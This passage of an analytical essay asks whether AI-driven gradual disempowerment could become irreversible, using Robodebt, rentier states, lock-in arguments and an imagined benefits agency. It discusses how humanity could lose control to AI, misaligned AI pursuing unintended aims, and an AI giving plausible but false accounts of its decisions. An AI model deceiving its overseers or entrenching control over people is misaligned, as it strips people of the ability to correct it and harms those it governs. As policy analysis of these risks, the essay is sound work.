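The legal flaw was also known early, as government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an averaged income did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the system. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so few people heard about this one.

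Robodebt continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling. It ended when Victoria Legal Aid took the case of Deanna Amato, a local government employee, to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone and conceded that Amato's debt was invalid.

The government could stop the calculation with little more than a decision, but repairing the damage took years. It had claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. It agreed to refund the money, paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2020 settlement and agreed to another A$475 million in 2025. Refunds and compensation come to more than A$1.3 billion, before legal and administrative costs. Some of the harm could not be undone. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the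 government pursued them for debts.

Robodebt used simple division, not AI, and nobody measured whether Centrelink's officers had lost any skill. The case is more useful as evidence about what makes automation reversible. People could still check the debts because the law defined income by the fortnight, lawyers and tribunal members outside the agency could apply it, and recipients had their own records. If an AI system had instead rated recipients' risk of fraud from hundreds of variables, they would have had nothing like a payslip to check the rating against.

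### What practice without automation can preserve

For an institution, the most useful result from the experiments is that people's work with AI is a poor guide to what they can do without it. The Turkish students' practice scores rose while their exam scores fell, and a government office that judged its staff by the number of cases they closed could likewise overestimate their skill. The results on novices probably also apply wherever juniors learn by doing cases that AI could do for them. The size of the effect over a career is unknown, since the trials lasted between a few minutes and a university term.

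The findings on relearning do not apply to an institution that has lost its people. The encouraging results from the 19 universities do not apply either, because they depended on instructors who knew their subject well and could tell when the AI was teaching it badly. An office needs experienced staff to design that kind of training, so the office would have to start before they retire.

Aviation has the longest record of requiring practice. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The simulator study suggests that pilots should also practise navigating without a map display, because controlling the plane was the skill they remembered best.

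In a benefits office, the equivalent would be for each officer to decide some cases from start to finish without AI and have an experienced colleague review the result. Junior officers should probably do more of these cases than senior ones. If a case takes one hour with AI and five without it, doing 5% of cases unaided would raise the average time per case to 1.2 hours, so the office would need 20% more working time.

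That would be expensive, but it would help preserve current staff's skills, their ability to notice the AI's mistakes, and a supply of people who can teach. It might not keep staff attentive, since the Polish doctors had plenty of unaided practice and still found fewer adenomas. An office that stops hiring will also eventually have no staff left to practise.

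## Would AI-driven disempowerment be irreversible?

An office that has lost its staff can recover if other offices have people who can train its recruits. That training would not be available if AI had taken over the same work everywhere, and the people in charge might not want to return the work to humans. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that such a change could permanently end humanity's influence over its own future, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

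### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that the economy, culture and the state mostly serve human needs, though very imperfectly. People can deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. But institutions also serve people because they cannot run without human labor and cooperation. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate, as when troops ordered to fire on a crowd will not do it.

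If AI did this work more cheaply, people would no longer be needed to do it. They would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what firms produce. AI could also collect revenue for the state, draft its laws and police its streets, and it would make most of what people read and watch. Until now, a group whose beliefs stopped it from working or feeding itself has tended to lose out to other groups, which limited how harmful a popular idea could become. That limit would weaken if AI did the work regardless of what people believed.

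The losses could also reinforce each other. In *Position*, the conference version of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that lives on taxes from AI profits. Such a state has little reason to represent its citizens, and it could use AI to shape their beliefs, making it harder for them to organise against it. This would be a capacity cascade in which officials lose skill and citizens lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

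### States that live off oil

No country has yet replaced most of its workers with AI, so the closest comparison is with rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from oil or another resource rather than from taxes. Rulers who do not need taxpayers have less reason to bargain with them.

Researchers dispute whether oil has this effect. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that these countries may have differed from others long before anyone found oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross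 replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began making autocracies less likely to become democracies only in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and started keeping most of the profit.

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil money helps autocracies last, the part of the comparison that matters most for irreversibility. Their finding is weaker evidence that oil money destroys a working democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one.

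The Gulf monarchies complicate the comparison further. Citizens of Qatar receive free health care and often well-paid public jobs, although the state hardly taxes them and they cannot vote out their ruler. A state can therefore look after people it does not depend on. Foreign workers do most of the work in Qatar but have even less influence than its citizens, so being needed does not protect people whose employers can easily replace them.

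AI could make rulers less dependent on other people than oil does, because an oil state still needs human police, soldiers and engineers. Income from AI might also be steadier than income from oil. When the oil price collapses, a ruler may have to raise taxes and start bargaining with citizens again.

### The case for irreversibility

Kulveit and colleagues explain how people might lose influence. To show that they could never regain it, one also has to explain why every way back would stay closed. The case needs five premises:

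1. AI replaces people in the work of governing.
2. People's capacity to do that work decays.
3. Those who control the AI systems do not need to restore it.
4. Competition punishes any country that restores it anyway.
5. No capable outsiders remain who could help.

If each of the five premises is 80% likely, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8^5). The 80% is only an illustration, but a conclusion that depends on several plausible premises can easily be improbable.

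### Would AI replace people in government?

Governments have good reasons to delegate work to AI if it is cheaper and faster than their staff, and each office can decide to do so on its own. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity as a whole could lose control as these local decisions, many of them reasonable, accumulate.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind treat technology as developing by itself while society gives way. They include feedback that worsens the losses but omit feedback that would slow them, such as protest and political conflict. People also act on what they expect, as in a bank run, so those who expect AI to take their jobs and influence might organise long before it does. Jedlička thinks this expectation alone could cause a social upheaval, which might redirect or even reverse the spread of AI.

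Opposition is a good reason to doubt any smooth path to disempowerment, but it may come late or fail. People can organise more easily against a mass layoff than against an office that leaves posts empty as staff retire. Robodebt's victims stopped the scheme only after it had sent out false debts for years. If AI becomes reliable enough, it will probably replace people in much routine government work. For it to replace nearly everyone, including judges and ministers, opposition would have to fail in almost every country.

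### Would people forget how to govern?

People lose skills they do not use, and an office that no longer trains juniors eventually has nobody who can do the work. Sahoo describes how this loss of skill could encourage people to delegate still more to AI, until they can no longer contest its decisions.

A government could keep its administrative skills by making some officials practise working without AI, as regulators make airline pilots practise. But pilots practise because the rule applies to every airline and crashes are impossible to ignore. When AI keeps producing good decisions, a finance minister looking for savings will struggle to see why the state should pay people to do the same work more slowly.

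Most practical administrative capacity would probably decay unless governments paid to keep it. Some skills survive without any economic use because people enjoy them. Millions still play chess, for example, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. But few people would assess benefit claims for enjoyment. Universities might preserve the theory of public administration, but they would have trouble preserving tacit knowledge without real cases.

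### Would anyone in control want it back?

Past rulers often had to share power or restore an institution because they needed people such as Somaliland's merchants or West Germany's experienced officials. A ruler whose AI systems collected revenue, ran the ministries and fought wars would need far fewer people, which is the most important difference between AI-driven disempowerment and the historical recoveries.

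*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, accepts that most people could lose influence this way but doubts that everyone would. Somebody would still own the AI companies. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If the systems earned wages, governments could take more than half of those wages in tax and give the money to people. The heads of governments and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control.

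The critic's main exception is misaligned AI, which pursues aims that people did not intend. The critic estimates that the disempowerment of all humans without misalignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, but gives no calculation for this figure.

Owning capital may protect people less than the essay suggests. Shares have value only while courts enforce the owner's rights, and people who own today's companies may own none of the companies that later dominate the economy. But even if the critic is right, most people could still lose their influence permanently, because a small group that controls an AI army would need the public little more than the AI itself would. Recovery is more likely under human rulers, since they quarrel and die, and a successor might want to restore what they took away.

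The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, because well-aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than human leaders. This may be true, but people could be wrong about the AI, which is a reason to keep the decision reversible.

### Would competition punish a country that tried?

A country that gave work back to people would probably pay more for slower decisions. If this lowered its growth from 5% a year to 3%, after 50 years its economy would be 38% as large as that of a rival that had started level with it and kept growing at 5%. Its leaders might fear that they could no longer defend the country.

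*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that countries could agree to hold back together, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they deal with each other repeatedly. Game theorists call this situation a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, either side gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats. If one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, restraint is the better choice when

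δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where T is the payoff from cheating while the other side holds back, R is the payoff when both hold back, P is the payoff when both cheat, and δ is how much each side values the next round compared with this one. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, δ needs to be only 0.5, so the leaders do not have to be very patient.

However, this result assumes that each side can see when the other cheats, and that cheating never wins the whole contest. If a burst of AI-driven military growth let one country defeat its rival, there would be no later round in which to punish it. Agreement also becomes harder as the number of parties grows, and the critic's attempt at the most plausible version of gradual disempowerment includes about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs.

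Much of government faces little competition of this kind. An army has to match its enemies, but a pension office can work more slowly without exposing the country to invasion. Competition might therefore prevent countries from restoring human control of weapons or finance while leaving them free to restore it in schools and welfare offices.

### Would any capable outsiders remain?

Societies that lost a capacity have often depended on places that still had it to recover. Electric Boat helped Britain with its submarines, and masons from Gaul built in stone for the English. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that humanity's resilience has rested on having many parts that do not all fail for the same reason. If every government relied on the same few AI systems, they could all lose the same skills at once.

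Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so some would probably still have capable officials after others had lost theirs. The imaginary inspectorate that was short of trainers could recover from even 1% of its staff, though it would take 94 years, longer than most people live. Foreign officials would also have to learn another country's language and laws. The bigger danger is that the slower countries would feel pressure to catch up in adopting AI before anyone asked for their help. Still, the premise that no outsiders remain would be false if even a few countries resisted that pressure.

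### Using AI to rebuild

AI could also make recovery easier than in any earlier case. The engineers who tried to make Fogbank again had only vague records. An AI system that ran a ministry could keep a record of every case it handled, including the information it used. It could give recruits old cases to practise on and correct their mistakes. It could also keep doing the ministry's work while they trained, so the public would not have to wait for them to finish.

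With no trainers left, the hypothetical inspectorate could never recover. But if AI could train new officials, money would be the only limit, and the inspectorate could grow from no officials to 1,000 in 20 years.

AI capable enough to replace every official would probably know enough to teach new ones, which weakens the case for irreversibility. If it were less capable, governments would have to keep some human experts, who could do the teaching. But an AI system might be good at the job and bad at explaining it, or might give a plausible but false account of how it reaches its decisions. Recruits who had learned only from AI might not notice, so they would need to check its teaching against something it did not control, such as whether a dam leaks or what is written on a claimant's payslip.

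Nobody has yet rebuilt an institution in this way. The trial at 19 universities had encouraging results for AI teaching, but instructors who knew their subjects had designed the tools. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could respond to the problem as it emerged, because it would develop slowly and they would have powerful AI to help. They would need to notice the problem while they still had some control over the AI.

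### Skilled officials and influential citizens

A country can have skilled officials without giving its citizens any influence. Nazi Germany had many competent administrators, who used their skills to confiscate the property of people it deported. Conversely, most voters in a democracy could not audit a company or inspect a dam, but they can vote out the government that employs the auditors and engineers. If AI did this work, voters could in principle still decide what the AI should aim for and change their minds later.

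*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity to set and reset goals. By this definition, a country that gave its AI systems goals in 2040 and could never revise those goals would have lost control, even if the systems followed them perfectly.

Influence still requires some competence, because voters cannot correct AI if nobody can tell them what it is doing. A small number of independent experts might be enough. In Argentina, a few economists outside the statistics office gave the public a better measure of inflation than the government did, though it took an election to restore the official measure.

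Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic means of restoring it. Failure to recover by a given date does not meet this condition. If people lost influence in 2050 and still had none in 2150, observers would know only that a century had passed without recovery. To call the loss permanent, they would have to explain why no realistic means of recovery could ever arise.

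They also separate permanent outcomes that follow a catastrophe from those that do not:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish permanent outcomes, such as extinction or lasting disempowerment, that follow a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that happen without one. Gradual disempowerment can fall entirely into the second group, so a government that prepared only for sudden disasters could miss it. They do not estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome after one, or the probability of a permanent outcome without one.

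Their condition is hard to meet for competence, because people could relearn skills from records, foreign officials or AI, or redevelop them by trial and error. It is easier to meet for influence, because those who hold power can deliberately block the ways others could regain influence, and might be able to keep them blocked.

### Could anyone keep control for ever?

Dictatorships have so far been temporary because rulers die, their successors have other plans, guards change sides and rival states invade. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do all human intellectual work could remove these causes of change. Such AI would not age. An institution could store many copies of a detailed statement of its goals, compare them to find errors, and replace any AI system that had drifted from those goals. AI systems loyal to the institution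 could also police its members and defend it from outsiders.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that the institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more if it were strong enough to face no serious outside threat. This lock-in would not depend on officials forgetting anything. The institution could let millions of people study public administration as long as none of them could take power.

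The argument concerns what would be technically possible, and it depends on AI pursuing a fixed goal very reliably. The idea of lock-in used to have less support. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a blogger's post about their own series, called the series' discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy", even though the series relied on the idea. Finnveden and colleagues' later paper is much more detailed, but it cannot test whether a real institution would last.

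A regime that is secure for only a short period could use that time to entrench itself for longer, and perhaps for ever. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this possibility "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025). A government that is safe for ten years, for example, might use them to develop better surveillance, which keeps it safe for another thirty.

If a regime has a 5% chance of losing power each decade, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But if it halves the risk each decade, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, its chance of lasting indefinitely is about 90%. Permanence therefore depends on whether rulers can keep reducing the risk, and a single unforeseen threat could raise it again.

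MacAskill thinks this century could have very lasting effects. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. His summary of the work, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better ...?*, lists several such causes, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and space settlement. He is not very confident that these things will happen.

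Lock-in is the best explanation of how a loss of influence could become permanent, but it fits a deliberate seizure of power better than a gradual drift. It requires somebody, or some AI system, with stable goals and enough power to enforce them. If AI systems took over gradually without anyone directing the process, society might keep changing, and a later change could give people their influence back. But gradual disempowerment could also leave people too weak to stop a later lock-in.

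### Taking a benefits agency back from AI

An imaginary benefits agency shows how these obstacles differ. It decides 3 million claims a year, and AI now makes nearly all the decisions. An official needs five hours to decide a claim without AI and works 1,500 hours a year. The agency would need 10,000 officials to decide every claim without AI, but only 500 remain.

Sienicki and Sienicki list six factors that affect whether people can intervene in a process that AI runs. People have to observe what the AI does, find the systems responsible, have the authority to act and be able to isolate those systems. It also matters how much essential work depends on the AI and whether there is an independent fallback. The table applies these factors to the agency and adds staff, records, money and political will.

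| What the agency needs | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|
| A way to notice errors, such as officials deciding a random sample of claims themselves | Errors continue until claimants manage to prove them |
| A list of the AI systems involved and a way to disconnect them from other agencies | Engineers have to trace and separate the systems first, or other services stop too |
| Readable records of who is entitled to what | Everyone has to apply again |
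| A way to keep paying people during the change | The agency keeps the AI running or freezes payments at their last amount |
| Officials who can decide claims and teach others | The agency looks for retired or foreign officials, or has AI do the training |
| Money for salaries | The agency takes back fewer claims each year |
| Legal authority to end the delegation | Parliament has to change the law or the contract |
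| A government that wants to end it, or a public able to replace that government | None of the other steps takes place |

A shortage of staff makes withdrawal slow and expensive. Suppose each experienced official can train one recruit a year, and each recruit can start teaching once trained. If nobody leaves, the number of officials doubles every year, so an agency with 500 officials grows to 10,000 in a little over four years. If it had kept only 20, it would need about nine years. Benefits work is quicker to learn than dam inspection, but these figures are still optimistic because some recruits would leave and others would be bad teachers. The AI could decide the remaining claims in the meantime, provided its decisions were still acceptable.

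Missing records would add to the work. If the AI had stored its reasons in a form that nobody could read, officials would have to decide all 3 million claims from the beginning. This would take 15 million hours, or a year's work for 10,000 people. 500 officials would need 20 years, so an agency with only that many would have to train more staff first or accept simpler checks.

Several gaps at once would be much more dangerous than one alone. An agency with few officials and no other way to pay people could not safely switch off an AI system that had started making serious mistakes. Some claimants would go without food or lose their homes, and later payments would not undo all of that harm, although the agency itself could still recover.

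Even with trained officials and perfect records, withdrawal becomes impossible when nobody with the power to order it wants it and nobody else can take that power from them. As long as voters can replace the government, this obstacle may last only until the next election. If the government has stopped holding elections, the obstacle could last until a revolt or a split among the rulers.

An AI-run benefits agency could not make disempowerment permanent by itself, but it could contribute. Rulers could use it to stop payments to people who joined a protest, and the AI would carry out the order without the hesitation human officials might feel. If the same rulers also had AI police and did not need anyone's taxes, the agency's former staff could know exactly how to run it and still have no way to regain control of it.
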